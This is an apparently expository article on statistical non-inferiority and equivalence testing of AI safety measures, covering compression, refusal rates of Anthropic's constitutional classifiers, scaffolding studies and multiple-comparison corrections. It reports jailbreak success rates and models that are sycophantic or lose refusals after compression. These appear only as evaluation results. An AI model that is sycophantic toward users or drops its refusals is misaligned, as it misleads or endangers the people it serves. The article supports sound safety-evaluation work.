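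Even an equivalence result limits only the change in the average score, so users can still lose correct answers they relied on. Singh found 145 comparisons in which the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a 198-question geography test, the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original got right, and the reverse for another 34. The exact McNemar test gives p = 1.0, yet the 95% interval for the change in accuracy extends about 8 points either way.

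### Significantly worse and still non-inferior

A significance test checks whether the interval includes zero, and a non-inferiority test checks whether it reaches the margin. The table shows several combinations of the two results with a 1-point margin, using data from Kübler and colleagues on Llama models compressed to run faster. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 25,282 questions and the 70-billion-parameter model answered 20,282. The intervals are calculated from the published accuracy losses and discordance rates.

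| Model | Loss | 95% interval for the loss | Verdict with a 1 pp margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point | −0.04 pp | −0.40 to 0.32 pp | No significant loss, non-inferior |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 0.61 pp | 0.33 to 0.89 pp | Significantly worse, non-inferior |
| Example with 1,000 questions | 0.80 pp | −1.2 to 2.8 pp | No significant loss, non-inferiority not shown |
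| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention cache | 0.79 pp | 0.42 to 1.16 pp | Significantly worse, non-inferiority not shown |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 pp | 1.29 to 2.17 pp | Worse by more than the margin |

The two findings in the second row are consistent with each other. The compressed 70B model is almost certainly a little worse than the original, and the loss is almost certainly less than a point. A developer should report both.

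The losses in the example and in the 8B model with the compressed attention cache are almost the same size. Only the second is significant, because its test had 25 times as many questions. Neither result supports a claim that the loss is below 1 point, though the second comes close.

If the whole confidence interval lies on the side of improvement, the tester can claim superiority as well as non-inferiority. The tester doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because any result that shows an improvement also shows that the loss is below the margin.

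### Who has to prove what

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of McNemar's test to detect whether a compressed model is less accurate than the original. Their null hypothesis is that the compressed model is as accurate as the original, so a model passes unless the data show that it got worse. In a non-inferiority test, the burden of proof is instead on whoever claims that the model did not get worse.

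The difference matters most when the test is small. The table assumes a discordance rate of 10%, a 2-point margin and one-sided tests at the 5% level.

| Questions | True loss of 3 pp: passes the detection test | True loss of 3 pp: passes the non-inferiority test | No true loss: passes the non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 2% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.4% | 64% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99% |

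With 100 questions, a model that has lost 3 points will probably pass the detection test. It will almost never pass the non-inferiority test, but most models that have lost nothing will fail that test too. A developer who must pass a non-inferiority test therefore has a reason to use more questions.

Testing for any loss in accuracy makes sense when a change should not affect accuracy. Kübler and colleagues mainly studied compressed models, but they consider it equally important to test changes to the software that runs a model. Many of these changes are meant to preserve accuracy, so any real loss points to a bug. When they reran one model unchanged and then with different software and hardware, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers changed between right and wrong, but their test correctly found no significant loss. The test flagged a compressed 70B model that had lost 39 points, which they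 attribute to a bug in the serving software.

Safety training deliberately changes the model, so a true loss of exactly zero is unlikely. A large enough test would detect a loss from almost any safety measure that reduces capability, even trivially. The smallest loss that was significant in Kübler and colleagues' pooled test was 0.29 points (p = 0.025). They acknowledge that a model that narrowly passes may still be slightly worse, and that a model with some loss can still be useful. Deciding whether a loss is small enough to accept requires a margin.

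### How many questions a preservation claim needs

If the true loss is zero, the number of questions that both models must answer is

n = (z_α + z_power)² × d / M²,

where d is the discordance rate. For a 95% interval and 80% power, the squared sum of the z values is again 7.85. With d = 0.10 and a 2-point margin, n is about 1,960. The test in the opening example had half as many questions, so its power was only 52% even if the training did no harm at all.

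Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions required. A 1-point margin requires about 7,850 questions, and a 3-point margin about 870. Doubling the discordance rate doubles the number.

Most safety measures probably cost something, and the formula then becomes

n = (z_α + z_power)² × (d − L²) / (M − L)².

The test has to distinguish the true loss from the margin, so the required number of questions depends on the difference between them rather than on the margin alone. As the loss approaches the margin, that number grows without limit.

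| True change in accuracy | Questions, 95% interval | Questions, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.5 pp | 1,256 | 989 |
| No change | 1,962 | 1,546 |
| Loss of 0.5 pp | 3,488 | 2,747 |
| Loss of 1.0 pp | 7,841 | 6,176 |
| Loss of 1.5 pp | 31,325 | 24,674 |

The table assumes a 2-point margin and d = 0.10. A developer who expects safety training to lower the score by half a point should plan for about 3,500 questions. A sample size chosen by assuming no loss would give only about 56% power if the score did fall by half a point. If the true loss is above the margin, adding questions makes the model more likely to fail the test, as intended.

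Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose results never change when testing for degradation. This can also reduce the number of questions a non-inferiority test needs, but the margin has to change too. If half of the questions are dropped and none of their results would have changed, a loss of 2 points on the full test becomes 4 points on the rest. With the margin doubled to 4 points and d doubled to 0.20, the test needs about 980 questions instead of 1,960.

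However, shortening a test by dropping questions is risky for safety training. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and dropped the questions that it always got right or always got wrong. When they then tested a 4-bit version on the full set, 356 of its 2,472 changed answers were on dropped questions. That share could be larger for a safety measure. If the measure makes a model refuse chemistry questions that it used to answer correctly every time, the shortened test would miss the entire loss.

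### Singh's figures for compressed models

Planning a non-inferiority test requires an estimate of d, and Singh provides the largest collection of these estimates. It covers 1,707 comparisons between an original model and a compressed version on one test or subtest, using models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median discordance rate was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points, so the change in score understates how often the models disagreed.

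Singh then tested each comparison for equivalence within 2 points and, separately, for a significant difference.

| Result | 1,398 comparisons, mostly of models from 2023 | 309 comparisons from one vendor's newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent within 2 pp | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significant difference | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

Around 70% to 78% of the comparisons were too small to settle the question. The newer models changed much less, yet a higher share of their comparisons was undecided. The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because, judging from the counts, 11 comparisons showed both equivalence and a significant difference.

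Singh uses the discordance rates to calculate how many questions each benchmark needs to show equivalence within 2 points with 80% power, assuming no true difference. MMLU needs 2,164. Treating the two models' results as unrelated would raise that to 7,727.

These figures are too low for an equivalence test. Singh's formula uses 1.645 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the power, and the paper's appendix justifies only the first value. With 0.84, each of the two one-sided tests has 80% power, so each fails 20% of the time when there is no true difference. One test fails when the observed change is too negative and the other when it is too positive, so the failures add up to 40% and leave only 60% power. For 80% power overall, each test may fail only 10% of the time, which requires 1.28 instead of 0.84. This raises every figure by about 39%.

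| Benchmark | Typical discordance | Non-inferiority within 2 pp | Equivalence within 2 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 4.8% | 749 | 1,037 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 14.0% | 2,164 | 2,998 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

The third column contains Singh's own figures, which are correct for a non-inferiority test at the one-sided 5% level. A developer who only wants to rule out a loss can use them unchanged. The correction can still affect whether a benchmark is large enough. For example, GSM8K's 1,319 test questions are enough to show non-inferiority within 2 points but not equivalence. After the correction, showing equivalence takes more questions than detecting a difference at the same margin, the opposite of what Singh says. On MMLU, showing equivalence within 2 points takes 2,998 questions,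 while detecting a 2-point difference with a two-sided test takes about 2,740.

The correction matters less if the models truly differ. With a true loss of 1 point and a 2-point margin, the test to rule out a 2-point gain almost always succeeds. Nearly all the risk of failure then comes from the test to rule out a 2-point loss, so 0.84 is the correct z value. The correction also doesn't affect Singh's comparison of paired and unpaired designs, because both used the same z values.

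Harder benchmarks do not necessarily need more questions. The original models had a median accuracy of 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU, yet GPQA needs about a third as many questions because compression changed fewer of its answers. Discordance varies a lot within a benchmark. A quarter of the MMLU comparisons had discordance rates of 25.9% or more. At that rate, even the non-inferiority test needs about 4,000 questions.

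Singh warns against applying these rates to compression methods outside the collection, and safety training is even less like the methods in it. Safety training may change more answers than compression does, because it aims to change behaviour. The rates are a reasonable starting point for a developer with no other data, but a pilot on the actual pair of models is better.

In a further experiment, Singh compressed the same models to 4 bits with two methods, calibrating each on a small random sample of text. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample reversed which method scored higher. Another run of the same safety training might likewise reduce capability by more or less, so a successful result may apply only to the run that was tested.

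### The cost of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The same method works for other drawbacks of a safety measure, such as wrongful refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a safeguard from Anthropic in which separate models screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They measured its effect on refusals using a random sample of 5,000 real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

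Anthropic's web summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the 0.38-percentage-point rise in the refusal rate was not statistically significant. The chart's error bars use the binomial standard error for each rate, which suggests that the comparison treated the two rates as coming from separate samples. If it did, a rise of that size is not significant when the average of the two rates is above about 0.95%.

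However, the two systems were apparently judged on the same conversations, and the classifiers can only add refusals to the model's own. In a separate sample of chemistry conversations, Sharma and colleagues counted only blocks on requests that the model had not refused itself. If the same was true of the 5,000 conversations, 19 changed from answered to refused and none changed the other way. The exact McNemar test then gives p = 0.000004.

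The table compares the two analyses. The first uses assumed refusal rates of 1.5% without the classifiers and 1.88% with them, because the text of the paper does not give the rates themselves.

| Analysis | 95% interval for the rise | p | Margin of 0.5 pp | Margin of 1 pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, assumed rates | −0.13 to 0.89 pp | 0.14 | Fails | Passes |
| Same conversations, 19 added refusals | 0.23 to 0.59 pp | 0.000004 | Fails | Passes |

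The rise in refusals is not significant in the unpaired analysis but highly significant in the paired one. The non-inferiority verdicts are the same in both. With a 1-point margin, the paired result is non-inferior even though it is significantly worse. Instead of reporting that the rise was "not statistically significant", Anthropic could have made the stronger and more useful statement that the classifiers do cause extra refusals, probably in fewer than 6 conversations per 1,000.

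Sharma and colleagues did not state a margin for this comparison. The closest thing to one is the limit they used when tuning the classifiers, a rise of at most 0.5 points in wrongful refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The observed rise of 0.38 points is below that limit, but the interval extends above it. If the true rise is 0.38 points, showing with 80% power that it is below 0.5 would take more than 20,000 conversations.

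Anthropic later treated the rise as a real drawback. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that the refusal rate and the extra computation made the first system less practical to deploy. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the extra refusals increased users' frustration, and reports that the new version refuses only 0.05% of harmless queries. In a million conversations, a rise of 0.38 percentage points would mean 3,800 more refusals, so a company could reasonably care about it whatever the p-value in a sample of 5,000.

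A safeguard's benefits and side effects also have to be measured on the same version. The first system is best known for withstanding more than 3,000 hours of attacks by human testers, but those testers attacked an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic. The 0.38-point rise was measured on the later version, whose 4.4% jailbreak success rate comes from automated tests.

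The average increase in refusals across all conversations can be much smaller than the increase for some users. In the sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4% (95% interval about 2.4 to 4.7 points). The same safeguard that passes with a 1-point margin on general traffic therefore clearly fails with that margin on harmless chemistry questions.

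## Choosing the margin and checking that the test could reveal a loss

Anthropic's classifiers passed a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin and failed one with a 0.5-point margin. When the result depends this much on the margin, the developer has to explain how it chose the margin. Drug regulators have the most experience with this problem, and part of their method applies to benchmarks.

### How drug regulators set a margin

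Non-inferiority trials usually compare a new drug with an established one because giving seriously ill patients a placebo would be unethical. If the margin is too wide, a drug that does nothing can pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore sets the margin in two steps, which it explains in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

The first step is to estimate M1, the established drug's whole effect compared with a placebo. The estimate comes from earlier trials, normally from the cautious end of their 95% confidence interval. The second step is to choose the margin, M2, which is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept. M2 cannot exceed M1.

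The FDA's worked example is reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Earlier trials had shown that the established drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1 points. The FDA decided that a new drug had to keep at least half of this benefit, so it set the margin at 1.05 points, half the lower limit. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in deaths of that size, and the FDA approved the drug.

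Heart drug trials commonly have to show that a new drug keeps at least half of the standard drug's effect. They rarely have to show more, because the trials would become too large to run, and the FDA admits that cost influences the choice of margin. Antibiotics have much larger effects than heart drugs, and their trials commonly use margins of 10 to 15 percentage points.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is stricter in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). It accepts a retained share as evidence that a drug beats a placebo. But to claim that a drug is not much worse than the established one, a company also has to explain why patients could accept the loss. The international guideline ICH E10 likewise combines statistical reasoning with clinical judgement and favours cautious margins, according to *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence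 Trial Design*.

### From a gain over the predecessor to a margin

Suppose a model scores 4 points higher than its predecessor on a capability benchmark, and its developer wants to add safety training. If the safety-trained version must keep at least half of the gain, the margin is 2 points.

The FDA's method would give a smaller margin because the 4-point gain is an estimate. If the comparison used 1,000 questions and the two models disagreed on 10% of them, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 2.1 to 5.9 points. M1 is then the lower end, 2.1 points, and the margin is about 1 point. This smaller margin quadruples the number of questions the test needs.

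The rule that M2 cannot exceed M1 is also useful here. If the model had gained only 1 point over its predecessor, a 2-point margin would let a safety-trained version pass even if it was worse than the predecessor.

When a safety measure has a large effect, requiring a replacement to keep only half of it is far too lenient. A cheaper replacement for Anthropic's classifiers that kept half of their effect would let the jailbreak success rate rise from 4.4% to about 45%. The EMA likewise says that a drug's large effect does not make a large loss acceptable.

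Developers may also want a wider capability margin because the safety-trained model is safer. The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. The EMA's draft does not let a company use an advantage it has yet to demonstrate to justify a wider margin at the planning stage. The EMA's rule seems better for safety training, since the developer also has to prove that safety improved. A developer can report a proven safety gain and a measured capability loss side by side, and let readers judge whether the gain justifies the loss.

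### User cost and measurement noise

A developer can base the margin on how a loss would affect users. For refusals, this means deciding how many extra refusals per million harmless requests would be tolerable and converting that number into percentage points. The EMA recommends looking at earlier cases in which a difference of known size did or did not matter, and consulting experts or patient representatives. In one such case, a 0.38-point rise in refusals frustrated Anthropic's users, which suggests that the margin for a general chatbot should be smaller than 0.38 points.

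A margin based on how much scores vary by chance shrinks as the benchmark grows. With a discordance rate of 10%, the 95% interval for a difference extends about 6.2 points either way on 100 questions and 0.6 points on 10,000. A tester who used these figures as margins would accept a loss ten times as large on the smaller benchmark, although the harm to users from a given loss doesn't depend on the number of questions.

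Setting the margin as a multiple of the standard error also removes the benefit of a larger test. If the margin equals 1.96 standard errors, a model passes only when its observed loss is below zero, so a harmless safety measure has a 50% chance of passing whether the test has 100 questions or 100,000. A margin of 2.8 standard errors raises this chance to 80%, again at any test size. The EMA considers it bad practice to choose an "arbitrary achievable margin" when a feasible trial cannot rule out an important loss. It wants the company to admit that the trial cannot support the claim.

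Run-to-run noise in a model's score is useful for calculating how many questions a test needs once the developer has chosen a margin on other grounds. It is a poor basis for the margin itself because random variation adds errors in some runs and removes them in others, while a true loss of 3 points adds about 30,000 wrong answers per million questions. Users who already live with 3 points of variation between runs might not notice that loss, but they would still get more wrong answers overall.

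### A separate margin for safety

A 2-point margin may be reasonable for a model that answers 80% of exam questions correctly. If the same model gives unsafe responses to 1% of harmful prompts, a 2-point margin would allow that rate to almost triple, to nearly 3%. The table shows how many prompts each model needs for 80% power if the true rate stays at 1%, using a 95% interval and separate prompts.

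| Margin | Unsafe rate the test must rule out | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pp | 3% | about 390 |
| 1 pp | 2% | about 1,550 |
| 0.5 pp | 1.5% | about 6,200 |
| 0.1 pp | 1.1% | about 155,000 |

With the 2-point margin and 2,000 prompts per model, an update that doubled the unsafe rate from 1% to 2% would pass about 74% of the time. The 0.5-point margin prevents this, but it still permits a rise from 1% to almost 1.5%. If both models answer the same prompts and half of each model's failures are shared, the 0.5-point margin needs about 3,100 prompts.

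A ratio can be a better margin than a difference when the failure rate varies between tests. The FDA switched to ratios for clot-dissolving drugs because better care was reducing deaths among all patients, so a fixed number of percentage points no longer equaled the same share of the benefit. To win approval, a later drug, tenecteplase, had to show that its death rate was less than 1.14 times that of the established drug. The upper confidence limit for this ratio in its trial was 1.104.

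Safety benchmarks have the same problem. Llama 2 7B has a failure rate of 13.9% on SORRY-Bench and 0.8% on HarmBench. A 2-point margin would allow the SORRY-Bench rate to rise by about a seventh and the HarmBench rate to more than triple. A limit of 1.5 times the old rate would allow only 1.2% on HarmBench, but almost 21% on SORRY-Bench. A tester can set both kinds of limit and require the model to meet them.

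The FDA's guidance does not advise on using non-inferiority trials to assess a drug's safety. The EMA's draft does, and it bases the margin on the largest acceptable increase in risk. For some outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon, a developer may find no increase acceptable. A non-inferiority test then has no suitable margin, and an upper limit on the new model's own failure rate is more informative.

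### Checking the test with a degraded model

A model can also pass because the benchmark cannot reveal a loss. Drug researchers call a trial's ability to detect a difference of a given size "assay sensitivity". Good trials of drugs for depression, anxiety or pain often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. If two such drugs perform equally in a trial, it may be because neither had any effect.

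A capability benchmark loses this sensitivity when it becomes too easy. Suppose every version of a model correctly answers the same 900 of 1,000 questions. If safety training reduced accuracy on the other 100 by 15 points, the overall score would fall by only 1.5 points. A jailbreak test can also be too easy for the model. Llama 2 scored perfectly when Nguyen and colleagues sent it undisguised requests once each, and a somewhat weakened version might have too.

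Careless work makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. The FDA warns that poor measurement and similar faults tend to make two drugs look alike, which can make a superiority trial fail but helps a non-inferiority trial succeed. Errors by an automated judge and bugs that affect both models' answers have the same effect on benchmarks.

Drug researchers can check assay sensitivity directly by adding a placebo group, but this is often unethical. AI testers can avoid that problem by running a deliberately degraded model on the same questions and requiring it to fail the non-inferiority test. For a capability test, this could be a heavily compressed copy or an earlier training checkpoint. For a refusal test, it could be the same model without its safety training or filters. For an over-refusal test, it could be the same model with a system prompt that makes it too cautious.

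It is not enough for the degraded model to fail the non-inferiority test, because even an undamaged model usually fails on a small benchmark. The tester should require the whole confidence interval for the degraded model's loss to lie above the margin. With 1,960 questions, a discordance rate of 10% and a 2-point margin, a degraded model that has truly lost 4 points meets this requirement about 80% of the time. The damage should be fairly small, because almost any benchmark would reveal a 40-point loss.

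*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used a similar check when studying whether language models can tell that someone has altered their internal computation. Eight open models did no better than chance. To show that the test could detect this ability, Ferrara trained a model to report such changes, and it classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly. This rules out a broken test, but because the trained model was nearly perfect, it does not show that the test would detect a slight ability. To address that possibility, Ferrara used an equivalence test, which limited any advantage over chance to less than 0.15 percentage points on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%.

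### Small losses across several releases

If each release is compared only with the one before, small losses can accumulate without any release failing. Suppose each new version is truly 1 point less accurate than the last. With a 2-point margin and about 7,850 questions, each has an 80% chance of passing. After five releases, the model has lost 5 points. Likewise, if each release adds 0.4 points to an unsafe rate that started at 1%, the rate reaches 3% after five releases, although every increase was below a 0.5-point margin.

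Comparing every release with the same fixed reference prevents this. The second version in the capability example is 2 points worse than the original, so it has only a 2.5% chance of passing, and the third will almost certainly fail. The EMA takes a similar approach for drugs. To show that a drug is not much worse than existing treatment, a company should usually compare it with the best treatment available, which may not be the newest.

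The developer has to keep the reference model runnable because it may need to answer new questions. Its stored answers are enough as long as the questions stay the same and the same judge scores both models' answers. But later models may have seen public questions in their training data, which would raise their scores and hide a loss. In that case, both models need to answer new questions.

### When the average hides opposite changes

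*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is one of the few AI safety studies to set an equivalence margin in advance, in this case 2 points in either direction. Gringras tested six models with and without three scaffolds, which are software that calls a model several times or gives it tools to complete a task. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion). Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 of them.

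In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. The map-reduce scaffold splits the question into parts, has the model answer them separately, and combines the results.

| Scaffold | Change in share of safe responses | 95% interval | Equivalent within 2 pp | Range across the six models |
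|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 pp | −1.2 to −0.2 pp | Yes | −2.8 to +2.4 pp |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 pp | −1.5 to −0.2 pp | Yes | −3.9 to +3.8 pp |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 pp | −8.1 to −6.4 pp | No | −15.5 to +0.9 pp |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold significantly reduced the average score but were still equivalent to using the model directly. This result is an average across six models and four benchmarks, so it may not hold for the particular model a developer deploys. With the multi-agent scaffold, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 each lost 3.9 points, while Llama 4 gained 3.8.

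Opposite changes on different benchmarks also cancelled out. The multi-agent scaffold improved truthfulness by 4.1 points and resistance to sycophancy by 2.1, and its refusal score changed by less than 2 points. Its overall change was −0.8 points, so its score on the bias benchmark must have fallen by roughly 8 points. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark were equivalent within 2 points.

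The largest differences between models appeared in the sycophancy test. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of safe answers fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, while the average across models rose by only 0.4. A developer who relied on the average would have missed the loss in Opus. Gringras concludes that testers need to check each model in each configuration.

The map-reduce result also shows how a test can change what it measures. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up the question. In a separate experiment with matched questions, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended answers changed the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats used different scoring methods, which may explain part of that change. The 7.3-point loss may still partly reflect a change in the task rather than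 less safe behaviour.

### Missing and truncated answers

Excluding unreadable answers can reverse a result. The scoring software could not read 3.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice answers with ReAct, compared with 1.0% without a scaffold. ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as wrong, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were excluded.

For drug trials, the EMA advises against routinely analysing only the patients with complete data. The closest equivalent for benchmarks is to count every unreadable answer as wrong instead of excluding it. This is the cautious choice when the new model has more unreadable answers. When the reference model has more, it lowers the reference model's score and makes the new model's test easier to pass. A tester should therefore report the number of unreadable answers for each model, and the result both with those answers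 counted as wrong and with them excluded.

A safety test may count a response as safe because it reached its length limit before any harmful content appeared, although a user with a higher limit would receive the rest. Gringras excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had reached the limit. The study had planned a limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text, usually short words or parts of words) for the scaffolds but used 1,024 by mistake. When many answers are missing, the best remedy is to raise the limit and run those prompts again. If 3% of a model's answers are still missing, its score could change by up to 3 points, more than a 2-point margin.

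These details can matter even when testers try to run the same test. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 blog post about the same study, describes a joint exercise by government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. The institutes ran one mathematics benchmark on one model and got different results, which they traced to differences in how they read the answers and in their token limits.

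### Good answers and lost refusals

A successful capability test does not show that a model is still safe. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether text quality could stand in for safety across 51 combinations of model and compression setting, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points, while the share of harmful requests that the model refused dropped by 12 to 68 points.

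The most extreme case was a small Llama model. After compression, its main quality score, which measures how closely a text matches a reference answer, rose by 8.5 points and its refusal rate fell by 68 points. A developer who checked only quality would have approved the compressed model. An automated judge assigned the labels, but none of the nine cases changed when a second model relabelled a sample of 11,470 responses.

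Compression does not usually cause this much damage. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, compressed nine models to 4 bits, and the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven. The clearest loss was in the model that was already weakest, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. The two studies used different models and safety tests, so their failure rates are hard to compare. Both found that some models became less safe, and Kadadekar's results show that a quality score cannot identify which ones, so the developer has to test refusals directly, with a margin chosen for refusals.

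### Objections to margins

The most common complaint about margins is that they are arbitrary. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies complained that the FDA's draft guidance defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and the final version did not provide a new definition. In its older guideline, the EMA concedes that no rule can cover every clinical situation.

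The complaint is partly right, since statistics cannot determine how much loss is acceptable. But a developer who reports "no significant difference" has also accepted a margin, set largely by the number of questions, without stating it or having to defend it. Stating the margin at least lets critics dispute it.

Developers might also choose the margin after seeing the result. The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan before collecting data. For a non-inferiority test, the plan should name the two models, the prompts, the judge, the margin and the reason for it, and the rule for missing answers. The EMA strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to prove that the data did not influence the choice.

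Gringras preregistered the study, and the plan is public, so readers can check that the 2-point margin stayed the same and see what changed. The study departed from the plan in several ways, including an extra model, a different regression method and far fewer alternative analyses. Gringras also replaced the original sycophancy questions after finding that they tested factual knowledge. The blog post adds that three of five predictions about the direction of effects were wrong, which would have been easy to conceal without a plan.

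Preregistration is weaker evidence for benchmarks than for drug trials. A trial takes years and leaves records at many hospitals, while a developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score, and then register a margin that the model will pass. Registering the plan before training finishes makes this harder, and using an outside tester with private prompts makes it even harder.

Reporting the smallest margin that the data support avoids much of the problem. This is the largest loss inside the confidence interval:

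smallest supported margin = observed loss + 1.96 × SE.

In the earlier example, where accuracy fell from 80.0% to 79.2%, the smallest supported margin is about 2.8 points, which readers can compare with the loss they would accept. The EMA is wary of basing formal conclusions on the observed interval, because doing so amounts to testing one margin after another and can increase false findings when a trial has several outcomes. The developer should therefore fix the margin for the main verdict in advance and report the smallest supported margin alongside it.

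Benchmark testers can usually avoid what the FDA calls the constancy assumption. In a drug trial without a placebo group, researchers have to assume that the established drug works as well as it did in earlier trials, which may not hold if the patients or the standard of care have changed. Benchmark testers can run the old model, the new model and a degraded model on the same prompts on the same day. The objection that benchmarks do not meet this assumption therefore matters only when testers take the old model's score from a published report.

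A greater disadvantage of benchmarks is that their scores are harder to translate into effects on users. The reteplase trial counted deaths, so its margin of 1.05 points had a direct meaning for patients. A loss of 2 points on a set of exam questions could barely affect users, or it could mean that the model no longer answers one kind of question they depend on. For refusals, a random sample of real conversations reduces this problem, because each extra refusal is one that a user would have received. Most capabilities have no such direct measure, so the developer has to argue from the benchmark to the harm that a loss would cause.

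## Handling several benchmarks, subgroups and repeated looks

Developers usually test a model on several benchmarks, harm categories and languages, and every comparison is another chance of a false positive. If two models are equally safe and a tester runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Testing several outcomes raises the chance of at least one false finding, a problem statisticians call multiplicity. Drug regulators worry mainly about false findings in a drug's favour, which a two-sided 5% test produces 2.5% of the time when the drug has no effect. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) puts the chance of at least one such finding at about 5% with two independent outcomes, 7% with three and 22% with ten. Correlation between the outcomes may reduce these figures, but the chance still exceeds 2.5%.

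### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose a new model has a lower unsafe rate than the old one in each of ten harm categories. The table lists invented p-values for these differences, from smallest to largest, with each correction's thresholds.

| Category | p | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
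| Malware | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| Hate speech | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| Weapons | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| Privacy | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| Harassment | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| Self-harm | 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| Defamation | 0.220 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| Illegal drugs | 0.480 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| Extremism | 0.740 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

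Without a correction, six categories are significant. The Bonferroni method lowers the significance threshold to 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which leaves two significant categories. Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of tests remaining, including that one, and stops at the first failure. This leaves three significant categories. Both methods keep the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. Holm's method always finds at least as many significant results as Bonferroni's, so it is usually the better choice.

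Under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, every row up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its limit counts as significant, which gives five categories. The method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, gives an equivalent formula that multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. The adjusted p-value is the smallest result at that rank or any later one. For privacy, this is 0.021 × 10 / 5, or 0.042. The 5% rate is an average over many studies, so false positives may make up more than 5% of any one list of five findings.

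The choice of correction can change a conclusion. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), seven candidate decision rules each had to show an error rate below 2.5%. The rule with the largest p-value, 0.0397, failed under Bonferroni, which set a limit of 0.007, but passed under Holm, which tests the largest p-value last, against 0.05. But the two methods often agree. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which audits how models treat combinations of personal attributes, planted effects in test data and found that Holm and Bonferroni flagged almost the same ones. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of the effects it flagged were real.

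Stricter significance thresholds require more prompts. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes 432 prompts per model in each category without a correction, and about 732 with a Bonferroni correction for ten categories. Holm never needs more than Bonferroni. The number needed for Benjamini-Hochberg depends on how many categories truly differ. If four of the ten reach significance, the threshold is 0.02 and each category needs about 552 prompts per model.

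These corrections can be too strict when the tests are strongly correlated, as they are when many models answer the same questions. Arawjo gives an example with eight models and five prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 comparisons. He recommends Shaffer's method or the Romano-Wolf method. Shaffer's method corrects only for the number of hypotheses that could still be true once others have been rejected. With three models, if A and B differ, C cannot equal both, so at most one of the two remaining hypotheses of equality is true and each can be tested at the full 5% level. The Romano-Wolf method resamples the data to estimate how strongly the tests are correlated. Arawjo recommends it only when there are at least 30 items.

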